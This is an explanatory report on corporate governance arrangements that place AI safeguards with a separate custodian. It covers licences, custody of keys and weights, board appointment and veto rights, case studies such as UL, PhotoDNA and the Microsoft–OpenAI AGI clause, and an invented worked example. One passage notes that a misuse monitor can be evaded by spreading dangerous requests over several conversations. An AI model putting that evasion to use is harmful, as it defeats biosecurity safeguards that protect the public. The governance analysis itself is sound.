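# Separating a company from the body that holds its safeguards: licences, custody and veto rights

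## What is being separated, and why

In most companies, the people who build and sell a product also control its safeguards, including the safety software, the test the product has to pass and the decision to release it. Some companies have given part of that control to a separate body, such as a charity, a trust, a committee or an outside board. This body may own the safety technology, store it, choose the company's directors or have the right to stop a release. Product certifiers, newspaper trusts and the foundations that own large Danish firms have worked in similar ways for decades. In the AI industry, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release at OpenAI.

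In this report, a safeguard is anything that limits the harm a product can do. The operating company builds and sells the product and earns the revenue. The custodian is a separate body that owns or keeps a safeguard, or can block a decision about it.

AI companies themselves state a particular reason to consider such arrangements. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. A company that can neither pay for the damage nor insure against it would leave most of the loss with other people, so the fear of paying is a weak reason for it to be careful.

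### One company, four ways of dividing control

Suppose a company called Dunmore sells an AI model that is very good at biology. Drug firms pay well for it. The same skill would help someone grow a dangerous virus, so Dunmore runs a monitor that reads every request and answer and blocks anything that looks like weapons work. A nonprofit, the Ashby Foundation, wrote and owns the monitor, and no drug firm would buy the model without it. Dunmore now has a stronger version of the model ready and wants to launch it in March, ahead of a rival. Ashby's engineers find that the monitor misses dangerous requests when a user spreads them over several conversations, and they want six more weeks.

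Ashby might have licensed the monitor to Dunmore, which means permitting its use on certain conditions. One condition would be the field of use, which sets out the purposes the technology may serve, such as civilian research on models that Ashby has tested. A March launch would then breach the contract, and Ashby could sue or end the licence. Both remedies have drawbacks, because a court might not rule until after the launch, and ending the licence would take the monitor away from a model that customers already use. Dunmore could also write its own monitor, so Ashby has leverage only while there is no good substitute.

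With custody, Ashby keeps something the product cannot run without, such as the cryptographic key that the new version needs to start. Ashby can then stop the launch by not releasing the key, without going to court. But it has to operate reliably every day, because a lost key or a failed server at Ashby cuts off Dunmore's customers. If the contract obliges Ashby to hand over the key whenever Dunmore asks, Ashby is only storing the key and has no control over its use.

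An appointment right is the power to elect and remove directors. If Ashby elects three of Dunmore's five directors, its influence reaches well beyond the monitor, since a board can postpone any launch, change any budget and dismiss the chief executive. But Ashby cannot give the directors orders, because they owe legal duties to Dunmore and must use their own judgment. Ashby can replace them, though probably not before March.

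Dunmore's charter might instead forbid any release without Ashby's written consent. This is a veto right, the power to stop a decision without the power to make one. Ashby could prevent a release in March by withholding its signature, but it could not make Dunmore repair the monitor or spend more money on it. The veto's scope also depends heavily on the charter's wording. If the charter requires consent for "new models", Dunmore's lawyers may decide that the stronger version is an update.

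Nothing stops a foundation from holding several of these powers at once.

### Which safeguards can leave the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive ties misuse to the safeguards that developers put in place and how they test them (Amodei, 2026). He ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training consists of thousands of small choices by the company's own engineers, so it cannot move to a custodian, but four kinds of safeguard can.

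Tools, and the intellectual property in them, are one of the things being separated. Software can be copied perfectly, so keeping a copy of the monitor gives Ashby no control over anyone. Control comes from the legal right to decide who may use it, and a licence is the natural way to exercise that right. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, by the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), suggests that governments could do this for a whole industry by setting up a nongovernmental body that owns patents, copyrights and trade secrets and lets only companies with proper governance and a commitment to safeguards use them.

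Anyone can read a published test standard and follow it, or pretend to. The valuable part is the mark on a product that shows buyers it passed the test. A certifier therefore licenses the mark and keeps the right to withdraw it.

Keys and model weights need to be held in custody. Weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. A legal right does little to stop a thief who already has a copy, so physical and technical possession matters more than ownership.

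Because the release decision is a judgment rather than an object, it can't be licensed or held in custody. An outside body can only influence who makes the decision, through a right of appointment, or block it with a veto.

### The pressure that separation is meant to resist

All of these arrangements rest on a suspicion that people who profit from a launch will judge its safety too leniently. The conflict is clearest in decisions about when to release a model. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains economically from time in the market with the best model, while each additional week of testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. He called the two "at least theoretically in tension". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same conflict across the industry, where voluntary commitments tend to erode because rivals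 can undercut a company that spends on safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives.

Employees at leading AI companies agree, at least in public. By July 2026, more than 1,200 of them had signed a petition accepting that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories know that pressure from their own work. But the belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

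Competition also limits what any custodian can achieve. Ashby's veto would stop Dunmore but leave the rival free to launch. McDonnell and Rozenshtein object that caution at one laboratory does little about a risk to everyone if its peers go ahead at full speed. The strength of this objection depends on the harm. If the danger is that Dunmore's own model helps someone make a virus, six weeks of repairs to the monitor are worth having whatever the rival does, although a determined user may turn to the rival. But a custodian at one company can barely reduce a danger that comes from the pace of the whole industry.

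Investors' returns are a second source of pressure, and investors already have their own means of control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms in an ordinary startup receive preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, along with board seats and often a veto over major corporate actions. Through the board, they can influence who runs the company and whether to sell it. The appointment right and the veto are therefore standard tools of finance, but it is unusual to give them to someone with no stake in the profits.

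When a company lists on the stock market, more people expect a return from it. Before Anthropic's flotation in November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said some investors might value the shares less because of the company's legal commitment to a public purpose. Accounts differ on how patient investors will need to be. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, based on the prospectus.

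Staff are often investors too. When Anthropic, last valued at $965 billion, filed for its listing, Fortune (2026) reported that the sale could make hundreds of employees millionaires. An engineer with such a stake who reports a fault in the monitor may be delaying her own payout. In 2023, OpenAI employees with valuable equity joined the campaign that brought Altman back after the board dismissed him.

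AI companies also have obligations to their suppliers. They commit to buying computing power years ahead, and postponing a launch delays the income meant to pay for it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of up to $517 billion for the agreements Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some suppliers have more than one source of leverage over Anthropic. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers it financing to help meet the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

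### The legal vocabulary

Directors manage a company and owe it and its shareholders legal duties of care and loyalty, called fiduciary duties. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law is the usual model. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits shareholders financially. In practice directors have some latitude, since courts seldom second-guess an honest business decision. Dunmore's directors could justify delaying the launch by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. Their legal position would be weaker if they admitted that the delay would cost shareholders money and benefit only strangers.

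A public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes that duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of this type of for-profit company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders with a large enough holding may sue to enforce this balancing rule, and it gives the public no claim of its own against the directors.

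Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on the duties of PBC directors until 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case. A private PBC needed money and agreed to a financing deal that would raise two investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, complaining mainly that the directors who negotiated the deal had not properly tested the market for a better one. The court dismissed the claims. Directors of a conventional company must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders when they sell control, but PBC directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of others it affects. The law also protects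 PBC directors if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

That protection helps a board that puts safety ahead of profit, but it seems to help a board with the opposite priorities just as much. Israel described the PBC form to TIME as "a flexibility, not a mandate". McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form has little effect by itself and that what matters is who chooses the directors.

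An ordinary share combines control rights (the power to decide) with economic rights (a claim to profits). A company can split the two by issuing several classes of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out an unusually thorough split. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Holders of Class N shares, mainly business partners such as suppliers, have the same economic rights as ordinary shareholders but almost no votes. (At OpenAI, by contrast, "Class N" is the stock that gives the foundation control.) A golden share is a narrower device that has little or no economic value but carries a veto over listed decisions.

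The custodian also needs a legal form. A nonprofit foundation may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and it has no shareholders to vote them out or sue them. This shields them from investors but leaves few people in a position to object if they neglect the mission. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can take a careless trustee to court, so the founders of a purpose trust have to decide who else will be able to do so.

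Overlapping directors, who sit on the boards of both the custodian and the operating company, give the custodian information it might otherwise never get. But if four of Ashby's five directors also sit on Dunmore's board, most of the people asked to veto the March launch also planned it.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Real arrangements mix these instruments and legal forms, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one: what does the custodian hold, what can it see, who pays it, and who can remove it? These questions help readers understand an arrangement, but good answers do not prove that it works.

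The first question is about the custodian's power, and whether the company could manage without what the custodian holds. How much the custodian can see of the company's work is a separate question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy under which the chief executive and a senior safety officer decide to deploy a model, then share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The trust therefore learns of a release in advance, but the policy gives it no veto. Ashby, by contrast, could have a firm veto but see only the test results that Dunmore chooses to send.

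Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing any supervisor by asking who can fire it and who pays the pension. Their example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that took millions from Enron and signed off on its accounts. If Ashby lives on Dunmore's licence fees, each week of delay may cost Ashby income too. A custodian can also lose its powers without anyone being dismissed. Many arrangements contain an override, a rule that lets others, such as a large majority of shareholders, change or cancel the custodian's powers without its consent.

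A custodian may still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA had broad legal powers over Credit Suisse. It voiced concern about the bank for years and used many of those powers, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it never used the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

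## Licences for safety tools and certification marks

A custodian can use a licence to gain some control over a company without holding shares in it or a seat on its board. It has to own something the company wants and write a contract that sets the terms of use. How much control it gets depends on how the contract is worded and whether the company believes the custodian would end it.

### The clauses of a safety licence

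A licence begins with a grant, which sets out what the company may do with the technology. ULSE, an American nonprofit, publishes product-safety standards, and the company UL LLC tests products against them. Their *UL Standards Access and License Agreement* (2021) gives UL LLC a worldwide, non-exclusive right to use the standards, so ULSE can also license them to other testing companies. A custodian that grants an exclusive licence can't offer the tool to anyone else and depends on one customer for its income.

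A field-of-use clause limits a licence to certain purposes. UL LLC may use the standards to test and certify products, but not in services meant mainly to make money from the standards. Microsoft's *PhotoDNA Cloud Service Terms of Use* (2018) let customers use its software, which recognises known images of child sexual abuse, only to stop such images spreading and to support investigations.

Most of the safety benefit would come from conditions on the company's conduct. In the Dunmore example, Ashby might require the company to run the monitor on every request, report failures within a day and postpone a launch when tests find a fault. Each duty has to be specific enough for a judge or arbitrator to tell whether Dunmore has broken it. ULSE's agreement requires UL LLC to pay, credit the source and protect the copyright, but no clause covers how well UL LLC tests products. If conditions are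 too strict, companies may refuse to license the tool, and then it protects nobody. Before 1980 the US government had accumulated 28,000 patents, according to a licensing guide from the Department of Energy (2019), and companies had commercial licences for fewer than 5 percent of them.

An audit right lets the custodian check whether the company is following the terms. Microsoft's customers authorise it to monitor and audit their use of the service. ULSE's agreement has no audit right, perhaps because ULSE controls UL LLC's parent company and can check in other ways.

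Engineers who use a tool every day tend to improve it, so the contract has to settle who owns the improvements. UL LLC owns the new test outlines it writes, while ULSE keeps ownership of any of its own text in them and gets a free licence to publish them. If ULSE adopts an outline as a standard, ownership of it can pass to ULSE. If Dunmore's engineers patched Ashby's monitor for five years and Dunmore owned every patch, the company would have part of a replacement for it.

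UL LLC may not sublicense the standards, although it may give its certification customers access to them on set terms. A ban on sublicensing means the custodian deals with every user itself. Allowing sublicensing spreads the tool faster, but the custodian loses some direct contact with users.

ULSE can terminate the licence if UL LLC commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 30 days. That period is reasonable for an unpaid bill but too long to stop a launch planned for next week. Either side may also ask a court for a temporary order, for instance to stop use outside the licence while a dispute continues. Microsoft can act much faster because it can suspend access at any time and its subscriptions last only 30 days.

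A sale can change who owns the tool or the company using it. UL LLC may not transfer its licence without ULSE's consent. ULSE can also end the agreement if it loses control of UL LLC, or if UL LLC sells substantially all the assets the licence relates to. UL LLC can end the agreement if ULSE sells the standards to one of UL LLC's competitors. A safety licence should probably also restrict the custodian's freedom to sell, because otherwise Dunmore could buy the monitor from Ashby.

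Bankruptcy law can override what the two sides agreed. If Ashby went bankrupt in the United States, the person managing its estate could reject the licence, which means refusing to keep performing it. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would then let Dunmore either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the monitor as they stood just before the bankruptcy, provided it kept paying royalties. Congress added this protection in 1988 so that companies would not lose technology they relied on. But Dunmore could not make the estate supply updates, and a monitor without updates gets worse as users find ways around it. The estate could also sell the monitor to raise money for creditors, and Dunmore would be an obvious bidder.

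Section 365(n) covers patents, copyrights and trade secrets, but not trademarks. The Supreme Court partly closed that gap in 2019, in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*, by holding that rejecting a trademark licence does not take away the licensee's right to use the mark. If Dunmore were the bankrupt party, Ashby would usually need the court's permission to end the licence. A clause that ends it automatically on bankruptcy is often unenforceable, though an exception can apply to patent and copyright licences.

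### Underwriters Laboratories

The UL Mark, the letters UL in a circle, appears on billions of products. The organisation behind it began in 1894 as part of a nonprofit and has since split into three. In 2012 the original nonprofit, now called UL Research Institutes, moved its testing and certification business into a company, now called UL Solutions. In 2021 the nonprofit moved its standards work into ULSE, of which it is the sole member. UL Solutions, the parent of UL LLC, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024.

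| Body | Form | What it owns | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL Research Institutes | Nonprofit | Its membership of ULSE, which gives it control | Nothing to UL Solutions |
| ULSE | Nonprofit | The UL standards and about 61.5 percent of UL Solutions' shares | The standards, to UL Solutions, for about $22 million in 2025 |
| UL Solutions | Listed company | The UL Mark | The mark, free to both nonprofits, and to manufacturers whose products pass |

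UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025) names the listed company as the owner of the mark. The company licenses the name to the nonprofits that control it. Law Insider's *Grant of License; Exclusivity Sample Clauses* reproduces part of one such brand licence. The licence is exclusive within the field of research, even against UL itself, and UL can end it only on the grounds the contract lists.

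Manufacturers therefore depend on a commercial business, UL Solutions, for the right to use the mark. They submit a product for testing, and if it passes, they may put the mark on it. To keep that right, they must accept continuing inspection, including factory visits and tests of samples. How often inspectors come depends on the type of product, the volume and the manufacturer's record. In its terms for one group of marks, UL Solutions (2024) also reserves the sole right to set the date by which a client must stop using a mark after a requirement changes.

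UL Solutions licenses its safety mark with conduct conditions and an audit, but it depends on fees from the firms it inspects. Its *Annual Report 2025* attributes about 28 percent of its $3.1 billion revenue to certification testing and another 33 percent to the continuing checks. A certifier that withdraws a mark gives up fees, and a manufacturer that dislikes strict inspectors can look for another laboratory. However, the mark is worth paying for only while buyers trust it, which gives the certifier some reason to stay strict.

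ULSE's power over UL Solutions comes mainly from its shares. UL Solutions' April 2026 *Proxy Statement* lists 77.4 million Class A shares with one vote each and 123.8 million Class B shares with ten. ULSE holds all the Class B shares, which gives it about 94 percent of the votes. ULSE names four of the twelve directors, and all four also sit on the board of UL Research Institutes. One of them, James Shannon, chairs the boards of both UL Solutions and ULSE. The company needs ULSE's written consent for mergers, large acquisitions, a new chief executive and several other steps, but decisions to grant or withdraw the mark are not on the list.

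ULSE has far more money at stake in its UL Solutions shares than in the licence fee, which is $22 million a year. It sold 33.8 million shares at $28 in the 2024 listing (UL Solutions, 2024), 20 million more at $49 that September (Latham & Watkins, 2024), and 12.5 million at $78 in December 2025. Those sales raised about $2.9 billion before fees, not counting extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. At the December 2025 price, ULSE's remaining shares were worth nearly $9.7 billion. Ending the licence would reduce the value of the shares it still holds.

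UL Solutions tells investors that ULSE's control lasts only until April 2031, seven years after the listing, or until ULSE's Class B holding falls below 35 percent of its size just after the listing. Losing control of UL LLC is also one of the grounds on which ULSE may terminate the standards licence. So as ULSE sells its shares, it has less to lose from threatening to terminate the licence, and fewer other ways to influence the company. The licence's first five-year term ended on 1 December 2026, with automatic renewal for three years unless either side had given notice a year earlier.

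The prospectus also warns that ULSE could publish standards that force UL Solutions' customers to redesign their products, and that those customers might retaliate against the company. This shows that the separation leaves ULSE free to put safety ahead of its subsidiary's sales, but not that ULSE has ever done so, since lawyers write such warnings to cover what might happen.

### PhotoDNA and the hash lists

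Technology companies look for known images of child sexual abuse with software that turns each uploaded picture into a short code called a hash. The software then checks the hash against a list of hashes from images that analysts have already identified. The software and the list usually come from different organisations.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, is the best-known software for matching images of child sexual abuse. It can match an image even after someone has resized or cropped it. Microsoft donated the technology to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, and offers it free to qualifying organisations. Customers of the cloud version allow Microsoft to give NCMEC their names and the number of matching images they uploaded. Microsoft decides at its sole discretion who may have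 access, and some applicants are its competitors.

Companies can instead get the code itself from the Tech Coalition, an industry association that sublicenses it for free to members and non-members, usually within a week of a request. Microsoft once limited PhotoDNA to child abuse images but now also permits its use against terrorist content and intimate images of adults shared without their consent.

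NCMEC hosts a shared list with hashes from its own analysts, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. According to Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*, the list is free for companies and its use is voluntary. The IWF offers its lists to members, who need a licence to use its hash list. That list draws on reports from the public, searches by IWF analysts and a British government database. More than 200 organisations used the IWF's services in 2025.

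The IWF attaches more conditions than NCMEC. Licensees of its hash list must complete the *Hash List Global Deployment Audit* (2025), stating where they use the list and at what point they scan. The IWF also has a separate list of web addresses. According to its *URL Blocking FAQs*, the licence for that list is non-transferable and requires companies to keep the contents secret, because offenders could use a leaked copy as a directory. Under its *Code of Practice* (2018), the IWF can also expel a member that breaks its rules on removing illegal material.

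Thorn, a California nonprofit that sells detection tools, is the clearest case of a provider withdrawing its technology. In June 2025 it told NBC News that it had ended its contract with the social network X because X had stopped paying its invoices, according to Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*. X announced that month that its engineers had built their own matching system. NBC News also found automated accounts on X flooding certain hashtags with hundreds of posts an hour advertising abuse material. An advocate quoted in Faithwire's *Inside the Fight Against Elon Musk's X and the Vile Child Content* (2025) called the problem "worse potentially than ever before". The timing doesn't show that losing Thorn's tool caused the increase, and matching software would catch only images already on a list.

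Thorn acted over unpaid bills, not over how X ran the tool. No case has surfaced in which Microsoft, NCMEC or the IWF cut off a company for misuse. It is hard to tell from outside whether their terms deter misuse, nobody enforces them, or removals happen quietly.

### When a threat to terminate is credible

A threat works if the company would lose less by complying than by defying it, and if the custodian would really rather carry it out than back down. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

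Dunmore wants to launch its stronger model in March, and Ashby wants six weeks to repair the monitor. The delay would cost Dunmore $5 million a week, and the extra testing would add $5 million in total, so complying would cost $35 million. Dunmore could build its own monitor for $30 million, but that would take 20 weeks. It also sells an older model that uses Ashby's monitor, and it would lose $12 million for every week it had no monitored model to sell.

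Ashby could end the whole licence or suspend it for the new model only. The licence has three years left. Ashby earns $8 million a year from it for the older model and would earn $4 million a year for the new one. Suppose that launching with the faulty monitor adds a one in 1,000 chance of an outbreak costing $30 billion, an expected harm of $30 million. Suppose also that a monitor built by Dunmore would be as good as Ashby's repaired one.

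| Invented figures | End the whole licence | Suspend it for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore's cost of complying | $35 million | $35 million |
| Dunmore's cost of replacing the monitor, with delay | $270 million | $130 million |
| Ashby's lost royalties | $36 million | $12 million |
| Expected harm that Ashby prevents | $30 million | $30 million |

Dunmore would lose $270 million if Ashby terminated the licence, so it should comply if it puts the chance of termination above about 13 percent (35 divided by 270). For the suspension, the threshold is about 27 percent. But Dunmore's managers can also estimate what Ashby would gain and lose. Ending the whole licence would cost Ashby $36 million to prevent $30 million of harm, and would leave the older model unprotected as well, so they may well conclude that Ashby is bluffing. The suspension is a smaller threat but more believable, because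 it would cost Ashby only $12 million.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the chance of an outbreak were twice as high, ending the whole licence would be worth it for Ashby too, at least before counting the risk from the older model. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so Dunmore can always argue for a lower one. If Dunmore had already spent the $30 million on a new monitor as insurance, it would gain by defying a suspension whenever the monitor was less than seven weeks from completion.

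The table also gives equal weight to lost royalties, which are Ashby's own income, and to harm, which strangers would bear. Ashby will weigh them equally only if its board takes the mission seriously.

### How licences fail

The most direct way for a company to escape a licence is to replace the tool, which is fairly easy in child protection. A 2025 survey by the Tech Coalition found 37 members using PhotoDNA, 21 using a Thorn product and 13 using PDQ, which Meta has released as open source. Seventeen had internal systems, and many companies ran several tools. That variety is good for detection, but it means no single owner can put much pressure on a company by threatening to withdraw a licence.

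Dependence on fees also weakens a custodian. The IWF's members fund the work that produces its lists, so expelling a large one would cut its budget. The *Global License Template* (2024), a model contract from the International Trademark Association (INTA), sets the royalty as a percentage of net sales, which ties the custodian's income directly to the launch. ULSE's fixed annual fee depends less on sales, although either side may ask to adjust it when the number of certification customers changes materially. Thorn had little income left to lose from X when it ended the contract, so its decision was much easier than the one Ashby faces.

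A company can also install a required tool and run it badly. It might scan only public posts, or leave matches waiting for weeks because it has too few reviewers. Microsoft can see some of this when images pass through its cloud service, but far less when a company runs the code on its own servers. The IWF relies on what licensees write on its form. UL Solutions does better by sending inspectors to the factory and testing samples, which it can afford because manufacturers pay for the visits.

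Termination has a more basic defect for safety tools, because a company that loses a detection tool can keep running its platform without it, leaving users less safe than they were under the breached licence. Removing a certification mark from a kettle, by contrast, warns buyers without making the kettle more dangerous, and may keep it off the market where a regulator or retailer requires certification. For tools, a better remedy would let the company keep protecting its existing products but bar it from using the tool in new ones. ULSE's agreement has a similar provision for when either side declines to renew the licence, letting current customers keep their access until their contracts end. If the licence is terminated for breach, however, UL LLC's rights end at once.

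A change in the law can remove a safeguard that both its owner and the company using it want to keep. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe* (2026) reports that the legal basis for platforms to scan voluntarily for abuse images in the European Union expired on 3 April 2026, after policymakers did not agree on an extension in time.

There is no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI safety organisation granting a developer a revocable licence to safety technology. The industry-wide licensing body that McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested remains a proposal. The nearest existing example is probably UL Solutions, which began offering AI safety certification in 2025, but it is a listed company and licenses a certification mark rather than technology. Makers of open-source safety tools have largely given up the power to withdraw them, and the best-known licences in the industry cover whole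 AI systems. Ashby's position in the example depends on drug firms refusing to buy a model without its monitor. Large AI developers can write their own monitors, and unless customers, insurers or regulators insist on an outside one, they have little reason to accept a licence that someone else can revoke.

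## Licences over advanced AI: Microsoft and OpenAI, Google and DeepMind

A licence can also protect people by letting a commercial partner use most of a technology but not the most dangerous part, however much the partner has invested. Two AI laboratories tried to do this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence in 2019, then gave up the exclusion in stages. DeepMind, which Google owns, spent years seeking a structure that would let it license its technology to Google from outside, but never got one.

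### The exclusion in Microsoft's licence

OpenAI's founders discussed a check on dangerous technology before the laboratory had a name. In October 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a safety board, which he called the "second key" for any release that could be dangerous. In another email a month later, he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Both emails became exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The exclusion that OpenAI agreed with Microsoft four years later was much narrower than the veto Altman had described, because it limited only what one partner could do.

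Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". The contract, which became public only during the Musk trial in 2026, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board, then six members, would decide when the company had built such a system. Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms would not cover it.

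Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI's wording excluded the AGI system itself from the licence, which suggests that Microsoft would have kept its rights to older models. The programmer Simon Willison describes a more drastic clause, which would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under either version, OpenAI could still have built, used and sold AGI. The exclusion addressed only the danger that a company run for its shareholders would acquire rights over the most powerful AI through an investment made years earlier.

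Microsoft had extensive rights below that line. It took an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Altman replied in a private message that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy for its own products but could still release its work itself. He wrote that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get the money with the least compromise.

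### What each side stood to gain

A great deal of money soon depended on the AGI decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that his company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had wanted to secure access to the intellectual property. GeekWire, which covered his testimony, also described a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion.

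OpenAI's board could threaten much of what Microsoft had paid for by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* says the clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities, but also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract and leverage when renegotiating it. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025). But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a disputed declaration would probably have led to a lawsuit with its largest backer. The clause was therefore more useful to OpenAI as a threat, and OpenAI never invoked it.

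In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI seem to have tried to make the trigger more precise by adding a financial test. The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, reported that under an undisclosed agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

The profit test was a sensible protection for Microsoft, since OpenAI could hardly claim to pass it while losing money, but it was a poor safety trigger. A model that helps people make biological weapons could be dangerous long before it could generate $100 billion in profits, and a careful developer might keep it off the market, in which case it would earn nothing. The test referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so an unsold model might have qualified in theory, but the board would have had to defend a profit forecast for a product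 that was not for sale.

According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, an unnamed source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If the source was right, the exclusion had lost most of its practical effect well before the companies publicly rewrote it.

### The October 2025 terms

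In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, OpenAI risked losing up to $10 billion in funding if the conversion did not happen by the end of the year. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September, which Microsoft (2025) announced in a three-sentence statement. They signed a definitive agreement in October.

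Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so the earlier exclusion no longer applied to models or products.

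A smaller exclusion remained for research. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods, and to models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Excluding internal models could matter for safety, because a laboratory's most capable model may spend months in internal use before anyone sells it. Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture and weights of other models, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them, because the exclusion did not cover these.

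Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply to the resulting models. The companies did not publish the limits, but said they were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would have restrained Microsoft only if it trained models on systems larger than those.

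The panel was a reasonable answer to the conflict of interest. Verified AGI would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with it, so a finding of AGI would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. But Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that neither company disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. Under the published terms, the panel could also act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. If OpenAI had chosen not to declare it, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft, which now held about 27 percent of the company, the panel would have had no claim to examine.

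### The end of the clause in 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own agreement had not changed. According to the statement, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

That assurance lasted two months, until the companies announced an amended agreement on 27 April. According to Microsoft (2026), it keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops sharing revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". GeekWire cites a report by The Information that the cap is $38 billion.

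Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, though he added "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, and The Decoder read it the same way.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What Microsoft gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Rights to technology short of AGI only |
| 2023 agreement, as The Information reported it | OpenAI, subject to a profit test of about $100 billion | Access to whatever OpenAI develops by 2030 |
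| October 2025 | OpenAI declares and an expert panel verifies | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI; research methods until verified AGI or 2030 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the announcement goes | A non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032; capped payments through 2030 |

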